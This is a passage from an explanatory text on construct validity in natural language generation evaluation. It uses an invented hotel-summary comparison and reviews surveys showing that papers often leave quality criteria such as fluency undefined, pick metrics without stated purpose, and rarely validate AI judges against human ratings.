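# Construct validity in evaluating generated text: defining the properties to measure before choosing metrics

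## Properties, measures and validity: the basic terms

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that studies systems that put information into words, for example by writing a weather report from sensor readings or summarizing a long article. Anyone who builds or buys such a system has to judge its texts without a single correct answer to compare them with. Several summaries of one document can all be correct, depending on focus and interpretation, as van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) note in *Natural Language Generation*. Evaluators therefore score texts on qualities such as fluency or completeness. They cannot observe these qualities directly, as they can a text's length, so they infer them from evidence such as a reader's rating or a count of matching words.

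Construct validity is the degree to which scores support claims about the quality the evaluator set out to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) gives the example of a benchmark, a set of test items with a scoring rule, that is meant to measure intelligence. If the benchmark has high construct validity, a model that scores well is in some sense intelligent. If its validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

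### Two summaries of one hotel

Take an invented case. A booking site wants to put a three-sentence summary for travellers at the top of each hotel page. The full listing holds 20 facts about the hotel: the neighbourhood, the nightly price, the distance to the station, breakfast, Wi-Fi, the lift, the cancellation terms and so on. Two candidate systems, A and B, can write the summaries, and the site must pick one. For the same listing, system A writes:

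> Nestled in the heart of the old town, the Hotel Linden offers a truly memorable stay for couples, families and business travellers alike. Guests can start the day with a generous breakfast before exploring the many charming streets nearby. Whatever brings you to the city, a warm welcome awaits you here.

System B writes:

> The Hotel Linden is in the old town, 300 metres from the station, with rooms from €95. The price covers breakfast and Wi-Fi, but there is no lift. You can cancel free of charge until 48 hours before arrival.

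Summary A reads like a brochure, and summary B reads like a notice at the front desk. Which is better depends on what the site's summaries are for, so "good" is too vague a criterion for choosing between them.

### Property, definition, measure

A property is an aspect of text quality that an evaluation is meant to measure. Psychologists would call it a construct, and researchers on text generation usually call it a quality criterion. Emiel van Miltenburg's *Evaluating NLG systems* (2023), a short guide to planning an evaluation, lists grammaticality, fluency, completeness, naturalness and appropriateness among other properties, and warns that no paper has room for all of them. He advises defining the chosen properties clearly before thinking about how to score them, then checking each candidate metric against the definitions.

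A definition of a property states in writing what counts towards it, what does not, and what the evaluator compares the text with. Operationalisation turns a defined property into a measure, which is anything that yields scores. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) sorted the measures in 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 into three kinds. In human evaluation, people judge texts by a guideline. An automatic metric is a formula or program that scores a text. The best known, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, usually written by a person. An AI judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. AI judges appeared in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, by which time human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%.

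For the booking site, the three kinds of measure might be a question to travellers, a program that searches the summary for facts from the listing, and a prompt that asks a language model how complete the summary is. All three could be meant to measure the same property, but none of them is the property itself. Reporting a BLEU score as "quality" confuses a measure with a property.

### Reliable and still wrong

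Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, pass on a handy pair of questions from the social sciences. Reliability asks of a measurement "can it be repeated?" and validity asks "is it right?" They illustrate the first with a person's height. If the true height is $h$, the $n$th measurement is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the error. When the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements settles on $h$. Now saw the first centimetre off the ruler. Every reading comes out a centimetre too high, the readings agree with each other as well as before, and no amount of averaging helps. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, match the two sorts of error to the two terms: random error is a problem of reliability, systematic error a problem of validity.

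Unreliability is often easy to spot. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Invalidity can be harder to spot because an invalid measure can be perfectly consistent. Suppose the booking site wants to know which system writes the more complete summaries and decides by counting words. A's summary has 51 words and B's has 39. The measure is perfectly reliable, since every recount gives the same numbers. Yet A's summary states two of the 20 facts (the neighbourhood and breakfast) and B's states seven, so the word count ranks the systems in the wrong order.

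The same word count would be a good measure of length if the goal were to fit the site's text on a phone screen. This is why Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, insisted that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and never to the test itself. We can't say whether BLEU is valid without specifying what it is meant to measure and for which texts. This matters particularly for AI judges because, according to Chehbouni and colleagues, researchers have mostly studied their consistency, over repeated runs or small changes to the prompt, and have looked much less at their validity.

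### Four levels from idea to score

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The levels are the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements. The paper's worked example is text that demeans social groups.

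The background concept covers everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group. To systematise it, an evaluator first picks the groups (for example, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a working definition, such as text with dehumanising or offensive associations. This definition is still too loose to score, so the evaluator draws on research in linguistics and psychology to find patterns that anyone could look for in a sentence: equating the group with an animal, an object or a disease. The evaluator then defines the extent of demeaning text in one output as the sum of the counts for each pattern. The result is a systematised concept, which is a definition, and the evaluator has not yet scored any text.

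The next step is operationalisation, in which the evaluator decides who will do the counting (sociolinguists, members of the groups, or cheaper crowdworkers who need more training), writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, runs pilots and sets the rule for adding up the counts. The evaluator then applies the finished instrument to a sample of outputs to produce the measurements. Wallach and colleagues add a further step called interrogation, in which evaluators question the validity of the instrument and its scores before anyone uses them.

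For the booking site, "completeness" is the background concept. The site might narrow it to the share of the listing's 20 facts that the summary states correctly. The instrument is then a checklist and two people to tick it, and the measurements are 2/20 for A's summary and 7/20 for B's. Without reading any code, a customer-service manager could object that no three-sentence summary could comfortably hold 20 facts, and that a traveller who cannot climb stairs needs to know about the lift far more than about the gym. Wallach and colleagues count this as a main benefit of separating the levels, since people who would never inspect a scoring script can still argue about what it should score.

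Many evaluators skip the second level and go straight from the idea to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues' examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping in language models. Both give a high-level definition of a stereotype and then rely on crowdworkers, who have to fill in the rest with their own ideas. Workers may disagree, for example, about whether a true generalisation about a group is still a stereotype, and the final score doesn't show this disagreement.

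The booking site can make this mistake by asking raters, "How complete is this summary, from 1 to 5?" Suppose two colleagues rate B's summary. The first checks it against the listing, finds seven of the 20 facts and gives it a 2. The second asks herself whether she could book from it and gives it a 5. The average, 3.5, matches neither view. Both would probably give the same ratings next week, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the problem. Comparing their ratings would at least show a gap, but the site might blame carelessness and hire more raters, when the two people are answering different questions. The same ambiguity affects tests of validity. In a shorter version of their paper, Wallach and colleagues (2024) quote Adcock and Collier's warning that testing a measure against a concept with several competing meanings may give a different result for each meaning.

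In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept their makers had named. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. The researchers suspect that the makers understood the shared terms differently, though a weak correlation between two benchmarks could equally mean that one of them is bad.

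Language models may make the second level more important, though also easier to skip. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, point out that a researcher can now ask a model to draft many scoring rubrics for one concept, each differing slightly in what it counts as part of that concept. Choosing a rubric then means choosing what to measure, and they leave that choice to theory and knowledge of the setting.

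Some good measures began without a definition, so it is fair to question writing one first. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the thermometer as an example. The notion of temperature arose because some things feel hotter than others. The mercury column roughly agreed with touch, then turned out to be steadier, and physicists eventually had a theory that explained why. Wallach and colleagues also allow for measurement changing the definition, since evaluators often return to the definition when they have practical trouble with an instrument. The booking site still needs a written definition, but it can start with a rough one and revise it once the ticking begins.

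### Two ways for a measure to fail

Messick divided the threats to construct validity into two kinds. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a measure is too narrow and leaves out part of the property. Suppose the site replaces its two checkers with a program that compares the numbers in a summary with the numbers in the listing. The program counts the price, the distance to the station and the cancellation deadline in B's summary, but misses the neighbourhood, breakfast, the Wi-Fi and the lift.

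A measure can also pick up something other than the property it is meant to measure, which Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. In his example, weak readers score too low on a test of subject knowledge because its wording is needlessly difficult. Scores can also be too high, as when an examinee already knows the passage in a reading test. On the booking site, a rater charmed by A's "warm welcome" may rate the summary too highly for completeness, although it states only two facts. AI judges are prone to a similar error. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which language models confused distinct properties, such as fluency and relevance, with one another.

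The consequences can be much more serious than a bad ranking. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The models predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for their needs. Costs reflect health, but they also reflect access to care, and Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, far fewer than expected given the country's racial gaps in health.

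Whether a quality is irrelevant to a measure depends on how the property is defined. Messick observes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, yet belong in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers' standards called for. If the booking site decides that summaries should also make a hotel sound inviting, A's warmth becomes relevant, but the site would do better to score it as a second property than to let it affect the completeness score.

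### From psychological tests to machine learning

Psychologists faced these problems first. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. The older approach was to check test scores against a criterion. For example, an employer who tests applicants with blocks cares only whether the scores predict good work, and can check that directly. Personality tests had no such criterion, so the committee introduced the term construct validity for them. Cronbach and Meehl, who both served on the committee, explained the idea at length in 1955.

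Cronbach and Meehl's "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955) describes a hypothetical test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what X measures. But anyone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because other explanations are possible, such as that X measures academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with the student's vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

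Evaluators of text similarly lack a criterion, and researchers often treat human ratings as one. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that these ratings may themselves be invalid, since researchers often leave the properties undefined or define them inconsistently. Cronbach and Meehl had made a similar point about psychiatrists' ratings of their patients, arguing that a rating may be no better a sample of the trait than the test.

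With no single yardstick, evaluators have to assemble evidence of several kinds:

- Face: the scores look plausible.
- Content: the measure covers all of the definition and nothing outside it.
- Convergent: the scores agree with other, already validated measures of the same property.
- Discriminant: the scores differ from measures of different properties as much as the properties themselves differ.
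- Criterion: the scores go along with an outcome that matters in its own right, now or later.
- Consequential: the effects of using the scores, unintended ones included, are acceptable.

Lists of the kinds of validity vary. Jacobs and Wallach list seven, of which predictive and hypothesis validity roughly correspond to criterion validity. Messick objected to treating the kinds as separate and interchangeable, and combined them all, including consequences, into one judgement about what the scores mean. That judgement is a matter of degree, and some evidence for it is stronger than other evidence. Face validity shows little more than that a measure looks plausible. Agreement with an unvalidated measure can mislead, because the two measures may share a flaw.

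Jacobs and Wallach did much to bring this vocabulary into machine learning with a paper they first circulated in 2019 and presented at a fairness conference in 2021. Evaluators of generated text have since adopted it, though Reiter's *NLG Evaluation* (2026) still lists construct validity among the field's unsolved problems.

### Judging the text or judging its effect

Criterion evidence needs an outcome, and for most texts the natural one is what the text does for its readers. Evaluators distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation, which Gatt and Krahmer's *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) credits to Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers. The survey's example is a system that writes weather reports for an offshore oil platform. An intrinsic evaluation tests whether the reports are readable and correct, while an extrinsic one tests whether they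 help the crew make sound decisions. Checking a summary against its listing is intrinsic because it doesn't involve a reader's task. Van Miltenburg notes that some researchers also use "extrinsic" for testing one component of a system by its effect on the final text.

Every evaluation in the booking-site example so far has been intrinsic. An extrinsic evaluation might show half the visitors A's summaries and half B's, then compare how many cancel or complain on arrival. This costs more and takes longer than intrinsic evaluation, which is far more common in published work. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a 2015 count in which about 75% of published systems relied on intrinsic evaluation, with the share rising.

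A measure can poorly reflect the property it is meant to capture. Reiter describes a study of language models that answered health queries. The models did well when the researchers gave them the patient's scenario directly or had another language model play the patient, but much worse with human users, who often explained themselves in a confused way. Reiter also observes that current models write fluently almost every time, so readability scores are now of little use for choosing between systems.

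Extrinsic results need interpreting too, because bookings depend on the price, the photographs and the season as well as on the summary. A's brochure prose might even sell more rooms than B's plain list, while leaving more guests to find out on arrival that they have to carry their suitcases upstairs.

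## What surveys found when properties go undefined

Before running its own tests, the booking site could look up how researchers have compared text generators. It would find thousands of papers that report scores for fluency, coherence, readability and similar properties. Several teams have reviewed large numbers of these papers, and their findings show that two papers reporting fluency may not have measured the same thing.

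### One name, fifteen meanings

In the best-known count, *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020), Howcroft, Belz and colleagues screened 578 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at two specialist conferences on text generation. The 165 papers that reported a human evaluation contained 478 evaluations, counting each property in each paper separately.

For each evaluation, the team copied the property's name, its definition and the question put to raters, where the paper gave them. They then paraphrased what the evaluators seemed to have measured, grouped paraphrases with the same meaning, and gave each group a standard name. The papers had used 204 different names for what the team counted as 71 distinct properties.

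If the 204 names had simply been synonyms, a dictionary would have solved the problem. But many names also had several meanings:

| Name in the papers | Number of meanings | Some of the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 15 | grammaticality; readability; resemblance to human writing |
| Readability | 10 | fluency; overall quality; usefulness for a task |
| Coherence | 8 | good ordering; appropriate content; fluency plus grammaticality |
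| Naturalness | 6 | clarity; resemblance to human writing; grammaticality plus naturalness |
| Clarity | 4 | ease of understanding; correct content, given the input |

Eight of the 15 entries for fluency are mixtures of two or three properties. One mixture appears twice in the published list, so the true total may be 14. The terms accuracy, correctness, informativeness and clarity could also share one meaning, that the text's content was right given the input.

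These differences in definition can change which summary is preferred. If fluency means grammaticality, hotel summaries A and B would score the same, because both are grammatical. A rater who takes fluency to mean readability might prefer B for its short sentences, while one who takes it to mean the polish of a human copywriter might prefer A.

Many papers do not give readers enough information to tell what was measured. Of the 478 evaluations that Howcroft and colleagues surveyed, 279 did not define the property being measured, 311 did not give the question raters answered, and 98 did not name the property. The survey reports the share of papers that define none of their properties as just over half in its results but about two-thirds in its conclusion.

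The questions that did appear in print were not always a help. In 50 cases a single question referred to two or more properties, and some referred to four. An example is asking about fluency with "how grammatical and readable is this text?" A rater who finds a text flawless but exhausting has to decide which half of the question counts for more, and the next rater may decide differently. (Splitting such questions is a matter of wording, and comes up later.)

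A serious weakness of the survey is that its annotators agreed poorly on which property a paper had assessed. To check the sorting, the team had several members independently label the same ten papers and computed Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the property assessed, alpha was 0.12 for nine annotators working alone, 0.19 for pairs who first settled on a joint answer, and 0.25 for the five most consistent annotators. Those five reached 0.71 on the much easier question of what task the system performed.

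The figures of 71 properties and 15 meanings rest on judgements that another team might well make differently. Howcroft and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to how little information the papers contained, and partly to annotators matching one name to several properties, which makes exact agreement harder. The first explanation supports their main point, because specialists who spent 25 to 30 minutes on a paper often could not agree on what it had measured. Overlap between some of the 71 categories, such as "understandability", "clarity" and "readability", may also have contributed. The counts of missing definitions are safer to quote because they need far less judgement.

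### Metrics without a stated purpose

Undefined properties are also a problem for automatic metrics, because a reader who knows the formula still has to know which property the score is supposed to reflect. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, checked whether 102 papers from 2023 explained this. They found 634 uses of metrics under 283 different names. The papers gave no reason for choosing the metric in about 77% of these uses, and in another 10% they cited only the example of earlier work. In 12% they gave some other reason, such as measuring fluency or diversity.

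Yang and colleagues examined whether papers state what each metric measures. Their survey used language models to extract details from 3,334 papers, but for this question two people read a random sample of 50 papers containing 183 mentions of metrics. One reader found a stated property for 28% of the mentions, and the other for 36%. Both found a property and agreed on what it was for 21%. Only 6% of the papers stated a property for every metric they used.

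Papers were least likely to name a property for the most popular metrics. They gave one for 12% of the mentions of BLEU and 11% of those of ROUGE, which also counts overlapping words and is common in work on summaries. They never gave one for BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words. The few explanations conflicted. One paper said BLEU measured coherence, another relevance, and a third how much content the text had kept. Papers named a property more often for metrics built for one purpose. Those that used Distinct, for example, tended to say that it measured diversity.

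Fifty papers are a small sample, and the two readers agreed only moderately, but the larger data set points the same way. In research on dialogue and summarization, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore tended to appear alongside whichever properties were most common, such as fluency, coherence and relevance. Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly choose metrics and properties independently, based on the popularity of each. But a metric and a property can appear in the same paper without anyone claiming that one measures the other, so this pattern alone can't establish what the researchers intended.

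### Named, but seldom explained

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined human evaluations of longer texts in papers from the main computational linguistics conferences. They read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in full and checked each for 20 details needed to repeat the study. Although 98% of the papers named the properties that people rated, only about half gave reasons for choosing them, with 25% citing earlier work. About half included the guidelines that raters followed. The typical paper reported seven of the 20 details.

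These numbers are generous because the team gave credit for any mention of a detail, however minimal. A paper that wrote only "we evaluate coherence" would count among the 98%.

Evaluation guidelines, where they exist, can be as vague as the name of a property alone. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, collected 227 guidelines from conference papers of 2020 to 2022 and had trained students mark the defects. They found at least one defect in 77% of the guidelines. The most common were ambiguous definitions, which left the task open to several interpretations, and unclear ratings, which did not explain the properties or the points on the scale. One guideline required crowdworkers to pick the better of two image captions, defined "better" as "more descriptive and/or figurative", and described the choice as subjective. This does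 not help a worker choose between a descriptive caption and a figurative one.

Ruan and colleagues also report that only 30% of the papers with human evaluations released their guidelines, compared with about half in the newer survey. The two teams searched different sets of papers and used different rules for what counted, so the difference may not reflect progress.

*Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that 78% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.

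These figures don't carry over directly to text quality, because the largest single topic was reasoning and 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, where an answer is either right or wrong. Only 13% used human ratings. The review does show that writing a definition down doesn't make people agree with it, though readers who can see the definition at least know what they disagree with.

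### Results that cannot be compared

Suppose the maker of system A advertises an average fluency of 4.6 out of 5, and the maker of system B advertises 4.3. The first asked raters whether the text sounded natural, and the second asked whether it was free of grammatical mistakes. Even if both studies were careful, the booking site can't conclude that A is more fluent, just as it couldn't rank two hotels by comparing one's star rating with the other's guest reviews.

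In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) distinguish two problems with definitions. Definitions may be clear but inconsistent, as with the two makers, so each score is meaningful but scores based on different definitions can't be compared. Or a definition may be so vague that raters can't tell what it asks for, as happened when the booking site's two colleagues gave B's summary a 2 and a 5 for completeness. Then even a single study's average may mix several properties. If everyone adopted the same vague definition, studies would be more uniform but no easier to interpret.

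The confusion even obscures which properties researchers measure most. Fluency is among the property names used most often in the papers that Howcroft and colleagues read, but when they sorted the evaluations by meaning, it ranked joint seventh, behind usefulness for a task, grammaticality and others.

Yang and colleagues found that fluency was the property human evaluations assessed most often, appearing in 806 papers. They had language models classify each property, given only its name, using a taxonomy that other researchers had built to resolve this confusion. Two people rated a sample of the classifications 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5, which suggests that the models classified the names sensibly. The ratings don't show how many of the 806 papers used "fluency" to mean grammaticality, readability, or something else.

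Some of this variety is reasonable. Mei and colleagues accept that studies with different aims should measure different things, and they ask researchers to explain their choices rather than make the same ones. A hotel summary and a bedtime story need not share a definition of coherence, but the difference becomes a problem when someone compares their coherence scores.

### Validated against the wrong property

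Researchers commonly defend a metric by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. This supports the metric only if the raters were judging the property it is now supposed to measure.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* describes confusion over what reference-based metrics measure. A 2009 study found weak evidence that they reflect language quality and none that they reflect content quality. A 2005 study had found nearly the reverse, with word-overlap metrics picking up similarity of meaning but missing syntax errors. In a 2019 study of news summaries, ROUGE did not correlate significantly with human ratings of any of four aspects, two of content and two of language.

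It matters which property the raters judged, because good language and good content don't always go together. In data from a 2004 summarization contest, ratings of language quality had almost no correlation with ratings of how well a summary covered its source. Suppose the booking site wants a metric for completeness and picks one because it "correlates with human judgement". If the raters in the study that found this correlation were judging fluency, the metric might favour A's polished brochure, which includes two of the 20 facts, over B's text, which includes seven.

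About half of the papers that Schmidtová and colleagues read had both automatic metrics and a human evaluation and could have checked one against the other, but only a small minority discussed how the two sets of scores related. The researchers may have meant the metrics and the raters to cover different properties, which would be a sensible design, but so few explained why they had chosen a metric that a reader usually can't tell.

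The same question now applies to AI judges, which by 2025 had become more common than human evaluation in these papers. After allowing for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an AI judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include a human evaluation, so AI judges do not seem to be simply replacing people. But of the 679 papers that used an AI judge, only 254 compared its scores with human ones. Another 179 had both kinds of score but did not compare them, although in about three quarters of these the judge and the people had rated at least one property in common.

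In studies that compared AI judges with human raters, the correlation depended on the property being rated. Across 70 papers checked by hand, the typical correlation was moderately high for overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the median was around 0.4 or lower, and results varied widely between papers.

A weak correlation between an AI judge's fluency scores and human ratings can have several causes. The judge may be bad at assessing fluency. The people and the judge may have understood the word differently, especially if neither had a definition. The human ratings may have been noisy. If nearly all the texts were fluent, the scores would have varied little, which can also weaken the correlation. An outsider can't separate these explanations without the definitions and the spread of the ratings.

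Hu and colleagues found more direct signs of confusion between properties when they had GPT-3.5 rate summaries that people had already scored. For some properties, the model's scores agreed better with the human scores for a different property than with those for the same one. Its scores for the four properties resembled one another much more than the human scores did, as though it were partly repeating one overall judgment. Its written explanations also brought in considerations that belonged to other properties. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the result is better evidence of a kind of error to look for than of how often current judges make it.

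Human scores can expose such errors only if they are sound themselves. Mei and colleagues found that researchers increasingly have both people and AI judges rate the same properties, often to check whether the AI judge can be trusted. They saw no obvious improvement in how such papers report the human ratings.

### What evaluators did and what they wrote down

All of these surveys are based on papers, and a team may have given its raters a good definition without printing it. Conference papers have page limits, and instructions to raters are easy to cut.

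In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) wanted to repeat earlier human evaluations. They found 177 papers and excluded unsuitable ones, such as those that would cost too much to repeat, which left 116. They could repeat fewer than 5% of these from public information alone, so they wrote to each paper's authors. They received replies for 39%, and 20 authors eventually supplied enough detail on 28 experiments. About three quarters of those experiments had given raters instructions, definitions of the properties, or both.

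This is a much better picture than the published papers give, so the surveys probably overstate how often raters had no guidance, though it is hard to say by how much. The 28 experiments come from researchers who answered their email and had kept their files, and who may also be more careful experimenters. The three quarters also includes experiments that gave raters instructions without defining anything.

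Incomplete reporting can hide poor practice as easily as good practice. The team picked six experiments to repeat and, while working through the details, found errors or design flaws in five of them that put the value of repeating them in doubt.

Much of the missing information probably cannot be recovered. Authors who were unable to help most often explained that they had moved on, usually from a graduate student position, and that nobody had kept the files. Some could not supply the texts their raters had judged.

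Surveys of this kind can't show how much a written definition improves the scores. They count how often definitions are missing and show what readers can't work out as a result, but they don't compare evaluations that had definitions with otherwise similar ones that did not. Testing the effect would require giving two groups of raters the same texts, with a definition for only one group, and checking whether that group's scores agree better with each other and with independent evidence about the property.

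## Listing the properties that could matter for a system

Evaluators can only define a property that someone has thought of. If those at the booking site start from popular metrics, they may overlook whether a traveller needs to know about the lift. So evaluators first make a long list of candidate properties, based on who will read the texts and what those readers will do with them. The list can be untidy, because the evaluators will define and cut properties later.

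Van Miltenburg's guide, *Evaluating NLG systems*, has ten steps, and the first four lead up to this list. The evaluator identifies the audience, then asks the people who will use the system what they want to do with it and which properties matter to them. Next, the evaluator reviews earlier work, including the metrics others have used and whether those make sense for the project. The evaluator then sets goals, predicts the likely outcomes and decides in advance how to interpret each one.

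The booking site's audience is travellers who mostly want to rule hotels out, many of them on a phone with several hotels open at once. Earlier work on summaries would suggest ROUGE, but it needs human-written reference summaries, which the site doesn't have. Deciding in advance how to interpret the outcomes is the most revealing step here, because someone at the site has to say which system would win if A's summaries were more inviting and B's more informative.

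Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, interviewed 18 people who build or study text generators and surveyed another 61. They found that the goals, assumptions and constraints behind evaluations were often partly or wholly unstated. Some participants gave little thought to users, and some confused the qualities they cared about with the metrics they used. At the booking site, one manager might assume that summaries should sell rooms and another that they should prevent complaints, and the two would list different properties without noticing why. If everyone knows there is no money for human raters but nobody says so, the team may leave out properties that only people can judge.

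Evaluators can build the list by interviewing people, sorting the errors in a sample of texts, consulting a published list, or deriving dimensions from readers' ratings. Each method misses properties that another would find.

### Interviewing readers and other affected people

Interviews and focus groups are still fairly rare in research on text generation, according to Reiter. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what they can reveal. The researchers asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs to write criteria for a language model's answers, for example about choosing a breakfast cereal or giving a hint in algebra. Participants wrote criteria after reading the request, then revised them after reading three answers. Five language models went through the same two stages.

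The specialists drew on professional standards. One dietitian wanted the model to recommend only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. The lay participants cared more about plain language, layout and whether the food fitted their budget. The models' criteria mostly restated the request. A booking site that asked only a language model what makes a good hotel summary could expect similarly generic advice.

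People's criteria also changed once they had seen answers. Before seeing any, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the text was understandable, and afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2. Their criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Reading real texts reminded people of properties they had taken for granted, but it also drew all three groups towards features that the answers happened to have, such as headings and lists. It therefore makes sense to interview travellers both before and after showing them summaries, and to keep both sets of remarks.

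Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, use "criteria drift" for the changes evaluators make to their criteria while grading. They watched nine practitioners grade a model's attempts to extract names from tweets. The practitioners needed to grade outputs to discover some of their criteria. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said. Some added criteria when they met a new kind of mistake. Two first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs in which most were. Adding a criterion usually improves a list, but an evaluator may relax one either because they understand the task better or only because they have got used to the system's mistakes, so the reason for relaxing it is worth recording.

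People who struggle to describe a good text in the abstract may find it easier to compare several. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians read three to five versions of an AI-written note about a patient's visit, picked the best and the worst, and wrote criteria for that case. They largely agreed that a good note is accurate and concise, summarises the conversation instead of transcribing it, and puts information in the right section. A general list of text properties might well have omitted putting information in the right section.

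Interviews are poor at finding problems that readers can't see. A traveller who reads only A's summary of the Hotel Linden doesn't know that the listing mentions a missing lift. Interviews also burden the people interviewed. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks with a university team that was building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching specialists grew tired of repetitive tasks and found it hard to design evaluation criteria because they knew little about language models.

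### Sorting the errors in a sample of texts

Error analysis identifies properties that could matter by looking at what goes wrong in the generated texts. Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021), in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, define a text error as a countable instance of something that went wrong, judged against the input data, an outside source of knowledge or the purpose of the text. Annotators find the errors, sort them into categories and report how often each category occurs. Many wrong prices, for example, suggest that accuracy matters, and many unexplained abbreviations suggest that clarity does.

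The booking site might draw 100 listings at random, shuffle the two systems' summaries and hide which system wrote which. Random sampling gives the least biased picture. Picking difficult listings, or summaries that earlier raters disliked, finds errors faster but exaggerates how common they are. Annotators' expectations also matter, since an annotator looking for wrong numbers may miss an odd tone. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest writing down expectations beforehand, perhaps in a public preregistration, and checking them against the results.

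Some features of a text are errors only for certain purposes. Formal language, for example, is an error in a text that should be informal. Likewise, "nestled in the heart of the old town" is an error only if the site is meant to inform and not advertise, so the annotators need to know the site's goals.

The researchers also advise against naming an error after its supposed cause, because the text alone doesn't reveal the cause. In their example, a footballer scores three goals but the data record only one, so even a perfect system would report the match wrongly. If B writes that a hotel has a lift when it doesn't, the error may come from the listing. The booking site should therefore list agreement with the listing and truth about the hotel as separate properties.

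A fixed set of categories can hide errors that fall outside it. *MATRI* (2026), a maternal health assistant, was first evaluated on medical correctness, completeness, clarity and cultural appropriateness, which were chosen after consulting specialists. When specialists then rated a sample of answers, their comments often raised problems that fit none of the four criteria, and the criteria went through three versions. These problems came to light because raters could write comments as well as give scores.

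Error analysis misses problems that appear only across many texts. Van Miltenburg and colleagues exclude bias and lack of variety from their definition of errors for this reason. If a system calls 500 hotels "nestled", each summary may pass inspection, but a traveller scrolling through the results will find the repetition absurd. Counting errors also reveals little about what a good text does well.

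Van Miltenburg and colleagues planned to compile a general classification of errors from published papers, but gave up because the papers reported so few errors. Of 71 suitable papers from three conferences between 2010 and 2020, only five included an error analysis.

Language models can do some of this work. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, had a model describe the most important problem in each faulty output, then sort the descriptions one at a time into existing or new categories. On 297 outputs that people had also annotated, the better models identified the problem correctly about two thirds of the time. That may be good enough for a first draft of a list, but the method examines only outputs that an existing metric has marked down. If the booking site used a program that checks numbers, the model would never be given a summary that had correct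 numbers but didn't mention the missing lift.

### Consulting a published list

Published lists help identify properties, such as grammaticality, that are so obvious that nobody mentions them in an interview. Two sources are the 71 properties that Howcroft and colleagues distilled from earlier papers and QCET, a later taxonomy of quality criteria. But a general list may leave out properties specific to the texts being evaluated.

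Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025), in *Eye of Judgement*, tried to avoid this problem when they built POLLUX, a benchmark for texts that language models write in Russian. They started with a grid based on Howcroft and colleagues' approach. It sorts criteria by whether they concern the text alone, the text in relation to the user's request, or the text in relation to outside sources, and then by whether they concern form or content. Ten panels of specialists, including editors, translators and professional writers in fields such as journalism and law, each filled in the grid for their own kind of text.

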